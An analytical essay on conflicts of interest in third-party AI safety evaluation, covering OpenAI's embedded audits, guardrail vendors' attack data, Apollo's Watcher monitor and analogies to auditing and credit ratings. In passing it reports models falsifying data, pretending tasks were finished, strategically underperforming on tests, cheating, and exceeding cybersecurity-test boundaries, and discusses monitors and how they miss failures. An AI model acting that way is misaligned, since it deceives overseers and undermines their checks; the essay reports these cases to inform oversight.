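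In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and said discussions were continuing. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

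The scope matters because Apollo planned to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not draw out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Records from one part of one model's training could help with the first claim but would hardly help with the third, which depends on what models did after OpenAI's staff started using them. Nightingale judged the access insufficient to assess the claims at all. If Meinke's description is right and the scope stays that narrow, Apollo could publish everything it writes and the public would still learn little about the other claims.

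Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published several weeks before the pilot, warned that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence on decisions. The quarrel at least shows that Apollo can complain publicly while the work is under way. An evaluator that depended on OpenAI's fees might have been slower to complain.

### What developers publish themselves

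Developers also hold failure data that evaluators never see, because they run far more tests and observe far more of their models' use. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in its models, alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explains how the company will track, investigate and disclose such cases. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

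OpenAI's six reports covered behaviour from the previous six months, so some cases may have been months old before the public heard of them. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides what qualifies. The reports are useful to other developers, but they cannot show how often such things happen, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many cases it examined or left out. Some places have laws that require serious incidents to be reported, but a report to a regulator does not automatically become public.

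Evaluators have failures of their own to disclose, though in one case the developer announced them. In August, OpenAI (2026) said that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. The testers' setups and controls had contributed to the incidents, so other evaluators running similar tests would want to know about them.

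Some delay in publishing is reasonable when a report could help attackers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems that assessors find before publication. Unless the agreement sets a deadline, a developer could postpone publication indefinitely by never finishing the fix.

Developers also publish little about what they do after an evaluator finds something. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The researchers extracted 1,120 findings about advanced models, 179 of which met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no public documentation of a specific and proportionate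 response that the developer attributed to the finding.

This finding is about missing documentation, so a company that fixed a flaw quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, would count as having no documented response. Even when the flaw is fixed, other developers cannot learn which repair worked. The 449 reports also show that evaluators already publish a good deal. Because the researchers started from published reports, they could not measure how much evaluators leave out.

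### What evaluators keep and what they give away

Evaluators have a good reason to keep some material private even from the developers they test. A developer that sees the questions in advance can train its model to answer them, and the test then measures very little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the developer also wants to protect its model, though each side needs something from the other to do the evaluation. The paper explores cryptography and specialised hardware as ways to run a test without either side seeing everything.

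When models fail on a secret test set, the results are failure data, and the evaluator could publish the failure rate and describe the kind of weakness without revealing the questions. Apollo Research does something like this in its free summaries of its findings on each model. Apollo reports, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data or pretended to have finished a task, and that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 strategically underperformed on tests. These short summaries are enough to warn users about the behaviour, but another developer would need the underlying transcripts to look for its causes.

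Evaluators have the most freedom when they need nothing from the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 as partnerships with companies. METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company's involvement. Anyone can download those models, so METR did not have to accept a developer's terms to test them. Without the developers' cooperation, however, METR could not look at internal monitoring records or earlier versions.

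### Companies that sell tests and guardrails

Commercial sellers have a stronger motive than METR or Transluce to keep failure data private. Lakera, one such seller, has been open about where much of its data comes from. It runs a free online game called Gandalf, in which players try to get a model to reveal a password. Lakera has told players that it may use their anonymised prompts in its own work. It advertises the resulting collection of tens of millions of entries as a strength of its guardrail.

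Lakera has also released a sample of 1,000 prompts from the game and a much larger set from a version that people played at a hacker convention in 2023. It still uses a private collection to attract customers, which confirms the commercial motive but does not prove hoarding. Many of the private entries are presumably variations on well-known tricks and would be of little use to others. To show hoarding, someone would have to find entries that exposed a serious weakness in other companies' systems and show that Lakera withheld them to increase sales.

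Gray Swan AI has published results from public competitions in which people try to break AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which it wrote with outside researchers, reports that more than 60,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3%.

A guardrail may process everything that a customer's users type, including medical details and trade secrets, so the seller's terms determine whether the seller can learn from failures in that data. Microsoft, which rents out a filter called Azure AI Content Safety, promises that it does not train the filter on customers' inputs and that the detection models do not store them. Customers can download Meta's Llama Guard and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails for free and run them on their own machines without sending either company any data.

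These arrangements protect privacy, but they leave the seller with little or no failure data to share. If the filter misses something harmful, only the customer may have a record of it. By contrast, a seller could reserve the right to use customers' data to improve its product while promising not to disclose it to anyone. Every failure would then improve the seller's guardrail without other developers learning about it. The customer could see this clause as an ordinary privacy promise, though the seller could remove names and confidential details before warning others.

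Customers have their own reasons to keep failures private. A bank whose AI agent sends money to the wrong account may fear lawsuits, regulators and lost business, and it gains little from warning other banks. The vendor of the bank's monitoring software may want to publish the case but be unable to get permission. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this vendor from one that never asked.

### What the public databases hold

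Several organisations collect reports of AI failures for public use. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, gathers reports of alleged incidents and near misses. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event. Most reports are news articles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically scans news coverage and sorts events into incidents and hazards (events that could have caused harm).

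Both databases depend heavily on what journalists hear about. A chatbot that insults a customer in public may lead to a dozen articles, but a company that catches its agent deleting files and restores them the same afternoon has no reason to call a newspaper. The databases therefore contain few near misses, even though these often reveal which safeguards work. They also rarely contain the logs or technical details a developer would need to find the same fault in its own system.

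Incident databases cannot show how common failures are. If the number of recorded chatbot incidents doubles in a year, chatbots may have become more dangerous, more people may be using them, or reporters may have become more interested. Telling these apart requires knowing how much people used the systems and how many failures went unreported. The databases don't contain this information, though developers and vendors have some of it.

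MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, launched an AI incident-sharing scheme in 2024. Companies can submit incidents in confidence, and MITRE passes anonymised data to a trusted group of contributors. This should bring in cases that companies would never give to a newspaper, but the public sees less, and a small deployer outside the group may not get a warning that a member receives.

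| Collection | Main source | Who can see it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News articles and public submissions | Everyone | Failures that never reach the news |
| OECD monitor | Automated scanning of news | Everyone | Near misses and technical detail |
| MITRE's incident sharing | Confidential submissions from organisations | A trusted group of contributors | Incidents that companies choose not to submit |

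None of the three would readily reveal that an evaluator is withholding failure data. A failure found in a private test has usually harmed nobody yet, so the press does not cover it. The evaluator itself would have to submit the record.

### No documented case of hoarding

The lack of a documented case of an AI evaluator withholding failure data for profit is stronger evidence that none has done so if such a case would probably have become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that at least one evaluator has done this. If such a case would have had an 80% chance of becoming public by now, hearing of none should lower their estimate to about 17%. If the chance of it becoming public was 10%, their estimate should fall only to about 47%.

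The lower figure seems closer to the truth. The evidence would be in private logs, customer contracts and internal messages. Contracts may forbid an evaluator's staff from discussing what they found, and outsiders have no list of its discoveries to compare with what it publishes. Researchers could measure the damage from secrecy among phishing take-down companies only because the companies shared their lists with the researchers. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison of guardrail sellers' attack collections.

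METR and Transluce have explained their terms in the most detail, but they would be unlikely to hoard failure data anyway, since neither depends on selling guardrails. Their good record is therefore weak evidence about companies that do. Lakera's advertising of its data is also weak evidence about its conduct, since almost any security company would do the same.

Still, without a known case, nobody can fairly accuse a particular AI evaluator of hoarding failure data. A rule aimed only at evaluators' profits would also not address the best-documented forms of withholding, which come from developers' control over access and publication.

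A comparison like the phishing research could show more clearly whether sellers hoard failure data. Several sellers would give a researcher their attack records, with the date of each discovery, under a promise of confidentiality. The researcher would check which records described flaws in other companies' systems, when the developers fixed them, and whether the sellers had warned anyone. Records that stayed private long after the fix, even though no client objected to their release, would be the best evidence of hoarding so far. The researcher would still have to rule out the possibility that the sellers simply hadn't made the effort to publish old records.

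## Can a firm test a system fairly if it also sells the protection?

Selling protection can make a firm's tests misleading in several ways. The firm may exaggerate a danger to win a sale, or go easy on a company that already buys from it. It may have to judge a guardrail it supplied. It may also test that guardrail on the same private attack records used to build it, which can mislead customers even if everyone involved is honest.

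### Prospects and customers

A firm can exaggerate a danger without reporting anything false. Suppose an attack on a chatbot works 3% of the time. If the tester repeats it 50 times and counts the chatbot as defeated when any attempt works, the chatbot has a 78% chance of failing. Both figures are accurate, and the higher one may be the right one to report, since real attackers can also keep trying. But a firm that sells guardrails has a reason to prefer the higher figure whether or not it suits the customer's situation.

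People in the industry already accuse each other of this conflict of interest. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, Hashim quotes Sam Altman comparing the publicity around Mythos, an Anthropic model, to announcing a bomb and adding, "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100m." Altman runs a competing developer, so he has a reason to play down Anthropic's warnings, which may be accurate even if Anthropic also sells protection.

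Cisco's test of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 is a better example of how a seller can handle this conflict. Cisco, a network equipment maker that had recently bought the AI testing firm Robust Intelligence, published *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* in January 2025. The researchers tried 50 harmful prompts on R1 and all 50 worked, compared with 26% on OpenAI's o1-preview. Cisco concluded that companies should use third-party guardrails, which it sells. But the prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection, so anyone who suspected exaggeration could repeat the test.

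The incentive reverses once a company becomes a customer, because a harsh report could drive it away. If a firm charges a bank $20,000 for an annual test and $200,000 a year for monitoring software, losing the bank would cost the firm $220,000 a year, eleven times what it earns from the test. Credit rating agencies that sold advice to the companies they rated faced a similar temptation to be lenient.

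A firm that was harsh on potential customers and lenient with existing ones could still have an average failure rate that looked normal. Comparing the two groups would not show whether the firm was biased, since existing customers might score better because the protection works. Another tester would have to repeat some of the tests in both groups.

### Judging one's own guardrail

A firm that tests its own product has a direct reason to be lenient, since a bad result means its customers paid for something that does not work. Self-review also leads to honest mistakes. If the engineers who built a guardrail never considered that an attacker could hide instructions inside an image, they probably won't think of it when they test the guardrail. An outside tester has blind spots too, but they are less likely to be the same as the engineers'.

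An outside tester does not help if it uses the seller's collection of attacks. Suppose a seller collects 1,000 attacks on a chatbot, 40% of which succeed. It builds a guardrail to recognise these attacks, and when it runs them again, 2% succeed. Someone else then writes 1,000 new attacks that are just as effective against the unprotected chatbot, and 18% of them get past the guardrail.

| Test (invented numbers) | Successful attacks out of 1,000 | Successes the guardrail prevented |
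|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 400 | |
| Guardrail, seller's own attacks | 20 | 95% |
| Guardrail, fresh attacks | 180 | 55% |

The guardrail is worth having because it stops more than half of the new attacks that would otherwise have worked. But a customer who relied on the seller's test would expect 20 successful attacks and get 180. The guardrail has learned features of the attacks in the collection, such as their wording, that new attacks do not share. Engineers call this overfitting. The usual precaution is to build the guardrail without some of the attacks and test it only on those. This test can still overstate how well the guardrail works if the collection contains many variations of the same trick, because each set will contain some of them. A stricter test uses attacks discovered after the seller finished the guardrail.

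A seller can understate its system's failure rate without meaning to, just by choosing the setting that tests best. Suppose it tries 20 settings on a test of 100 attacks, and every setting would really let 18% of attacks through. The results will differ by luck. If luck affects each setting independently, the best of the 20 will typically let through only about 11 attacks, and the seller may sincerely advertise a failure rate of 11%. With 2,000 attacks, the best result would typically be above 16%.

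### How private test data hides the gap

A tester should be able to expose the gap between 2% and 18% with only 50 fresh attacks. About one should succeed if the seller's figure is right, and about nine if the true rate is 18%. A tester who treated five or more successes as a warning would catch the weaker guardrail about 96% of the time and would almost never flag one that really let through 2% of attacks.

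If the seller keeps its collection of attacks private, an outside tester cannot tell which ones the guardrail has already seen, which makes it hard to find new ones for a test. Many well-known attacks will be in the collection, so a test that uses them will make the guardrail look better than it is. Outsiders also cannot run the seller's test on competing products. When one vendor advertises a 2% failure rate and another 5%, the difference may be entirely due to the attacks they chose.

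Customers learn little about how often a guardrail misses attacks from using it, because it raises an alert when it stops an attack and does nothing when it misses one. A bank might see hundreds of alerts a month and reasonably conclude that the guardrail works well.

Withholding failure data and slanting a judgement are separate problems, but here the withheld data hides the slant. If the seller published the whole test, though, attackers could study it and other vendors could build their products to pass it. The seller could instead let an outsider inspect the test in confidence, remove anything the seller used to build the guardrail, and run the rest.

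### Apollo Research and Watcher

Apollo Research evaluates AI developers and also sells Watcher, which checks what coding agents are about to do and blocks risky actions. Apollo reports in *Announcing Watcher Live* that the real-time version catches 93% of high-severity failures. Fixed rules immediately approve or refuse 55% of actions. A cheap AI model then looks for anything suspicious and passes about 6% of all actions to a more capable model, which rates their severity from 1 to 10. By default, Watcher blocks any action rated 6 or above.

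To measure how many failures Watcher catches, Apollo inserted failures of chosen types and severities into records of real coding sessions. This produced 1,965 actions from 900 sessions. A scientist at Apollo labelled more than 100 attack steps by hand, and the company used those labels to check an automated process that could label thousands more. Apollo then adjusted Watcher's context, models and thresholds "to achieve the best results on our evaluations". The announcement mentions no final test on failures that weren't used to make these adjustments, and no test by an outsider.

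The 93% figure is therefore a case of self-review, and Apollo chose Watcher's settings using the same kind of data that produced the figure. Choosing the settings this way probably had a modest effect. If all ten severity levels were equally common in the data, about 590 actions would be high-severity (8 to 10), and picking the luckiest of 20 settings would improve the result by only about two percentage points. A bigger uncertainty is whether inserted failures resemble those agents commit on their own. The labels also follow Apollo's severity scale, so the test partly measures whether Watcher's judgments match Apollo's view of what is dangerous.

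The average also doesn't show which severity levels Watcher has trouble with. Watcher caught every failure at levels 9 and 10, so all its high-severity misses were at level 8, which includes an agent creating an unmonitored helper with broad permissions. If there were equal numbers of failures at each level, Watcher would have missed about 21% of those at level 8.

Readers can work this out because Apollo Research published its method in unusual detail, including the severity scale, the list of dangers and the models it uses. Outsiders can also try a free version on new attacks. Both make an independent test much easier, but they don't replace one.

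Apollo's customers and the developers it evaluates overlap less than they might. According to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, users of its product Watcher include engineering teams at multinational enterprises and at growing companies that build agents. Apollo evaluates advanced models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But Watcher still depends on both of these developers. By default it runs on one model from each, though customers can choose others, and it works with both developers' coding agents.

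Apollo has also tested monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI built themselves. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* describes a July 2026 trial of Anthropic's auto mode, which decides whether a coding agent's next action should go ahead. In September, Apollo tested a similar OpenAI feature, Codex auto-review. Customers with an excellent built-in monitor would have less need for Apollo's Watcher, so Apollo could gain from finding the built-in ones weak. However, Apollo is helping OpenAI fix the vulnerabilities it found, which counts against a suspicion of bias because the fixes strengthen a rival to Watcher. The same conflict could arise in Apollo's current work inside OpenAI, which also covers monitors.

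Apollo's warnings about AI agents also help to sell Watcher. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), which introduced Watcher in February, begins by describing agents that lie to their users and delete data. Evidence from organisations with nothing similar to sell supports these warnings. METR, for example, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating.

### Goodfire, OpenAI and Anthropic

Goodfire has ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. When Goodfire announced Anthropic's investment in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained it in a statement. The following year Goodfire raised money at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The investors named in Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* do not include Anthropic, but the list ends with "and others". Even if Anthropic did not invest again, it may still hold its original shares.

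OpenAI then considered buying Goodfire. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Altman and other leaders spoke with the company several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The reported price was at least four times Goodfire's valuation earlier in the year. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without selling, and he invites readers to judge its motives accordingly. Turning down that much money is some evidence that Goodfire's leaders care about more than a quick sale, though they may also have expected a better offer later.

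Goodfire will use its own platform to analyse OpenAI's models in its embedded assessment there, mainly to monitor, debug and align training runs.

Goodfire's interests do not all favour the same result:

- A harsh report on OpenAI could help Anthropic, one of Goodfire's investors.
- A friendly report could keep OpenAI interested in buying Goodfire or hiring it again.
- Any report in which the platform finds something important would advertise the platform.

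Nobody can predict from these ties whether Goodfire's findings will be too harsh or too lenient, and there is no evidence that it has altered any. Self-review could become a problem later if Goodfire assesses a model that it helped to fix during training, because it would be judging its own repairs.

Much about these ties is already public, because Goodfire announced Anthropic's investment and OpenAI announced that Goodfire would use its own platform. But Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the announcements do not say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He adds that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the assessment on that basis.

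Transluce, another of OpenAI's assessors, is a nonprofit and takes no payment for its pilot. It too makes a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, called Docent, and it may use some of its own tools at OpenAI. It could therefore also want its tools to look good, but it has no shareholders who would profit and no shares for OpenAI to buy.

### When a larger company buys the tester

Testing firms can also develop a conflict of interest when another company buys them. At least four have accepted offers since 2024, three from security vendors and one from an AI developer.

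| Testing firm | Buyer | Announced | What the buyer sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | 2024 | Network equipment and security products |
| Lakera | Check Point | 2025 | Security products |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | 2025 | Products that run and protect online applications |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 2026 | AI models and agents |

The first three already sold protection as well as tests, so the purchases did not create their conflicts of interest. But the new owners have many more customers, and a worrying test result could help sell them a guardrail. CalypsoAI had published a ranking of AI models by how well they withstood its attacks. F5 can profit from such a ranking without favouring any model, because low scores for all of them suggest that every company needs protection.

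Promptfoo is different because its buyer, OpenAI, makes the systems under test. OpenAI (2026) described Promptfoo as a security platform that helps companies find and fix vulnerabilities in AI systems during development. OpenAI said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running "AI coworkers". A company using Frontier could then test an agent running on OpenAI's model with a tool OpenAI owns, and use the records to show its managers or regulators that the agent is safe.

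Many software makers supply tests for their own products, and customers benefit from them but may wrongly treat them as independent. OpenAI could also weaken Promptfoo without corrupting any result, for example by putting less effort into developing new attacks that work especially well against OpenAI's models. There is no evidence that it has done so. Kovacs reports that OpenAI promised to keep improving Promptfoo's open-source version, whose code anyone can read and change. If OpenAI removed an embarrassing test from that version, outsiders could notice and restore it, but they would find it harder to notice if OpenAI never wrote the test at all.

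More purchases may follow. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reports early talks by OpenAI to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes vulnerabilities in open-source software. Each purchase gives the buyer expertise but leaves customers and regulators with one fewer outside firm to hire.

### Does selling protection make a firm a better tester?

Firms that both test AI systems and sell guardrails can argue that each kind of work improves the other. Running a guardrail shows them attacks that a laboratory might not have invented, and testing many systems teaches them what a guardrail has to stop. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* describes tuning the company's product with research on tens of thousands of real coding sessions and more than 40 kinds of failure.

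Some of this knowledge reaches the public. While developing Watcher, Apollo Research found that monitors nearly always do better when given more of an agent's history, that they do worse without the agent's own messages, and that leaving out the results of its tool calls saves a lot of money for a small loss of accuracy. It published these findings for other researchers, and competitors can use them too.

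The other half of the defence is that revenue from selling protection can fund research that no donor would. As the worked example about secrecy showed, a search that nobody pays for may not happen.

Both arguments are good reasons for a firm to build products and test systems, but much weaker reasons to let it judge its own product or a customer's system. Apollo used its knowledge of monitors to find weaknesses in Codex auto-review, which it had not built. Similarly, a firm could sell guardrails to hospitals and banks, use the income to test AI developers' models, and have someone else test its guardrails. It would then not be judging its own product or a customer's system, though it would still have a conflict of interest, because alarming results about the developers' models could help it sell guardrails.

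### Auditors who also sold consulting

Accountants have argued about the same question for decades. Miles Brundage (2026) compares AI with audited company accounts and argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to check leading developers' safety claims. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that he also sees financial auditing as a warning about auditors depending on money from the companies they audit. His organisation, AVERI, takes no cash from the most advanced AI companies, though it accepts free use of some of their models.

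The best-known warning is Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in outside partnerships. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Early in 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and thought the fees might one day reach $100 million a year. The Powers report (2002), an investigation by a committee of Enron's board, found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of these partnerships, LJM and Chewco, on top of its normal audit fees. Andersen then audited accounts that depended on how those partnerships were treated.

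Enron was therefore a valuable customer, and Andersen was reviewing its own work there. The case is still poor evidence that consulting caused the failure, because Andersen would have risked losing $25 million a year in audit fees by confronting Enron even if it had sold only audits. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, but the charge was about destroying documents, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

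Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which names eight kinds of service that an auditor may not sell to a listed company it audits, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial information systems. Several of these would have the auditor checking its own work. Auditors may still sell these services to companies they do not audit. They may also sell other services, such as tax advice, to an audit client if the client's audit committee approves in advance.

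Researchers had only just begun to get the data needed to judge such a ban. From February 2001, American companies had to disclose how much they paid their auditors for audits and for other services. Two studies published in 2002 used these first disclosures and reached different conclusions.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, looked for signs that managers at about 3,000 companies had adjusted their reported profits. One sign was large discretionary accruals, which are the parts of reported profit that depend on managers' estimates instead of cash received or spent. The other was a profit that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. Both were more common at companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors. Companies that paid higher audit fees showed fewer of these signs. Share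 prices also tended to fall slightly when companies disclosed high non-audit fees.

*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined auditors' own decisions to issue going-concern warnings, which they must add to their reports when they seriously doubt that a company can survive the next year. Clients hate these warnings. Of the 1,158 financially troubled companies in the study, 96 (8.3%) received one for the first time. Auditors with large non-audit fees were no less likely to issue one. The researchers suggested that fear of lawsuits and of a damaged reputation outweighed the extra income.

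Neither result is decisive. A fast-growing company may buy a lot of consulting and also have unusual accruals, without either causing the other. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew re-examined the question with a similar sample in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (2003). They found that the results of Frankel and colleagues depended on how their study was designed, and found no systematic evidence that auditors had given up their independence.

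The going-concern study, however, had only 96 warnings. Suppose half of its companies paid high non-audit fees, and their auditors gave 39 warnings while the other companies' auditors gave 57. That would be almost a third fewer, but a simple comparison would narrowly miss the usual standard for statistical significance. The study used a more elaborate method, so this is only a rough guide to how large a difference the study could have missed.

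The findings may also be compatible. A going-concern warning is public, and if a company collapses without one, investors know to sue the auditor. Accruals involve hundreds of estimates that outsiders rarely see, so an auditor can give in to the client on a few of them at little risk. If side income sways auditors, it should do so mainly where nobody can check their work. A seller's score for its own guardrail on a private test is more like an accrual than a going-concern warning, because outsiders can't readily check it.

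*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) comes closest to testing self-review. It compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. Companies that paid their auditor to design financial systems or do internal audits were not significantly more likely to need corrections, even though Congress had banned both services. Those that bought tax advice from their auditor were less likely to need them, which fits the argument that non-audit work gives auditors useful knowledge. But companies that bought other, unspecified services were more likely to need them. The study could count only errors that somebody found, so if an auditor hid a client's mistakes, that client would have been counted among the companies that needed no correction.

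The audit research therefore gives little support to a ban on everything else an evaluator might sell. It is less informative about a firm that scores its own guardrail, because none of the three fee studies measured a conflict of interest that direct. A similar study of AI evaluators would require data on what each client paid for testing and for protection, and a record of later failures to compare with the evaluators' verdicts. Much of that record is in the private logs of the firms and their customers.

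## What happened when credit rating agencies were paid by those they rated?

Credit ratings are easier to check than audits. A rating predicts whether a borrower will repay, so researchers can compare an agency's grades with which borrowers later defaulted. Several studies have tested whether agencies gave better grades to borrowers who paid them. Most found that they did, though economists still argue about how much harm this caused.

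A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to default and how much investors would recover if it did. Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades run from AAA, for borrowers with an extremely strong capacity to pay, down to D, for those in default. Most grades have plus and minus versions, and each step is a notch. Bonds graded BBB− or better are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative. Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that some pension and money market funds may hold only investment-grade bonds, and that the capital banks and insurers need depends on the ratings of their assets. A borrower just below investment grade can therefore gain a lot from a one-notch upgrade.

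### Why agencies began to charge issuers

Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. They had the problem Arrow described, since a subscriber could pass a rating on to people who hadn't paid. Moody's began charging issuers (the companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds) in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Becker and Milbourn cite an observation that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. Photocopiers made it harder to stop customers from sharing ratings, though the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused the change.

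The issuer-pays model largely solved the withholding problem, because investors could now see ratings for free. It also gave agencies better information, since they consider a company's non-public information only if the company pays. But their income now came from customers who wanted high grades. In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the value of most transactions, so a $500 million bond could bring in about $212,500.

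### How an issuer shops for a grade

In rating shopping, an issuer asks several agencies for a preliminary opinion, then pays for and publishes only the most favourable one. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. For example, if each agency's opinion is correct on average but has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one notch, an issuer that asks three agencies and publishes the best rating gets a grade about 0.85 notches too high on average.

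In this example, investors are misled because the issuer withholds the two lower opinions, even though no agency has slanted its judgement. Ratings become biased when an agency that keeps losing business loosens its assumptions to match a more lenient competitor. Economists call this catering.

Companies have little opportunity to shop for favorable ratings on their ordinary bonds. According to Becker and Milbourn, Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. The agencies can do this because companies publish a lot of financial information. In structured finance, which turns pools of loans into securities, an issuer can prevent an unwanted rating by keeping the details of the deal private.

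### What failed in structured finance

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) divides the income from a pool of mortgages, bonds or other debts into layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top one can earn an AAA rating even if many of the debts are mediocre.

The rating depends heavily on whether the debts are likely to default together. For example, a pool might hold ten $10 million loans, each with a 10% chance of defaulting and paying back nothing. The lower tranches absorb the first $30 million of losses, so investors in the top tranche lose money only if at least four loans default. The chance of this is about 1.3% if defaults are independent and 10% if all ten loans always default together. An agency can therefore make the top tranche look almost eight times safer by changing an assumption that outsiders would struggle to check.

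A 2009 draft of Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* describes how banks and agencies settled the assumptions behind a CDO's rating. The people designing a CDO had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely result before asking for a rating. They could then discuss the assumptions with the agency and change the size of the tranches. If they still disagreed, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

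CDOs began to suffer large losses in mid-2007, and the agencies downgraded many AAA tranches over the next two years. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for Congress, called the three largest agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". A Senate report attributed the rating errors partly to conflicts of interest. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, reached a similar conclusion, according to the SEC's *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M*.

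Griffin and Tang report that S&P's president defended the agency before Congress in October 2008, saying that virtually nobody had foreseen the collapse and that an SEC examination had found no evidence that S&P had lowered its standards to please issuers. Agencies paid by investors could have made the same mistakes about house prices, so the failures alone cannot show what difference issuers' fees made.

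### S&P's change of payer

Moody's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers four years before S&P did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. During those four years, Moody's gave higher grades than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its grades rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's grades too.

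Jiang and colleagues studied bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 and found that S&P's grades rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, which saved issuers roughly 10 basis points in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its grades only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

The higher grades could still have been more accurate if S&P had previously been too harsh. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies started charging issuers, they predicted defaults better and earlier, relative to investor-paid agencies. It interprets the higher grades that Jiang and colleagues found as a sign of better information. Both explanations may be partly right. Paying clients could have given the agencies useful private information, and the most valuable clients could also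 have received some leniency. The pattern among S&P's clients fits bias somewhat better, unless the issuers with the most to gain also provided the most useful information.

### Fitch's arrival as a competitor

More competition among rating agencies may worsen this conflict of interest, even though competition is a popular remedy for such conflicts. Becker and Milbourn studied how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed as a third agency, Fitch, grew. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than others, so the researchers could compare industries while allowing for trends that affected them all.

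Where Fitch had a larger share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings were a poorer guide to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also predicted default less well. In one of the paper's calculations, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

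Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is reputation. An agency risks future business when it gives an undeserved grade, but competition makes that future business less valuable. Leniency pays when

extra income now > chance of exposure × future profit lost.

Suppose leniency would earn an agency $2 million, with a 10% chance of exposure that would cost it $30 million in future profit. The expected loss is $3 million, so the agency is better off rating honestly. If competition halves the future profit at stake to $15 million, the expected loss falls to $1.5 million, and leniency becomes more profitable than honesty.

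Fitch chose its industries, and it may have grown fastest in those where defaults were becoming harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn checked whether companies' accounts had also become worse predictors of default and found that they had not. The causal claim is still contested, and Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the same market with further controls for this selection problem in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015).

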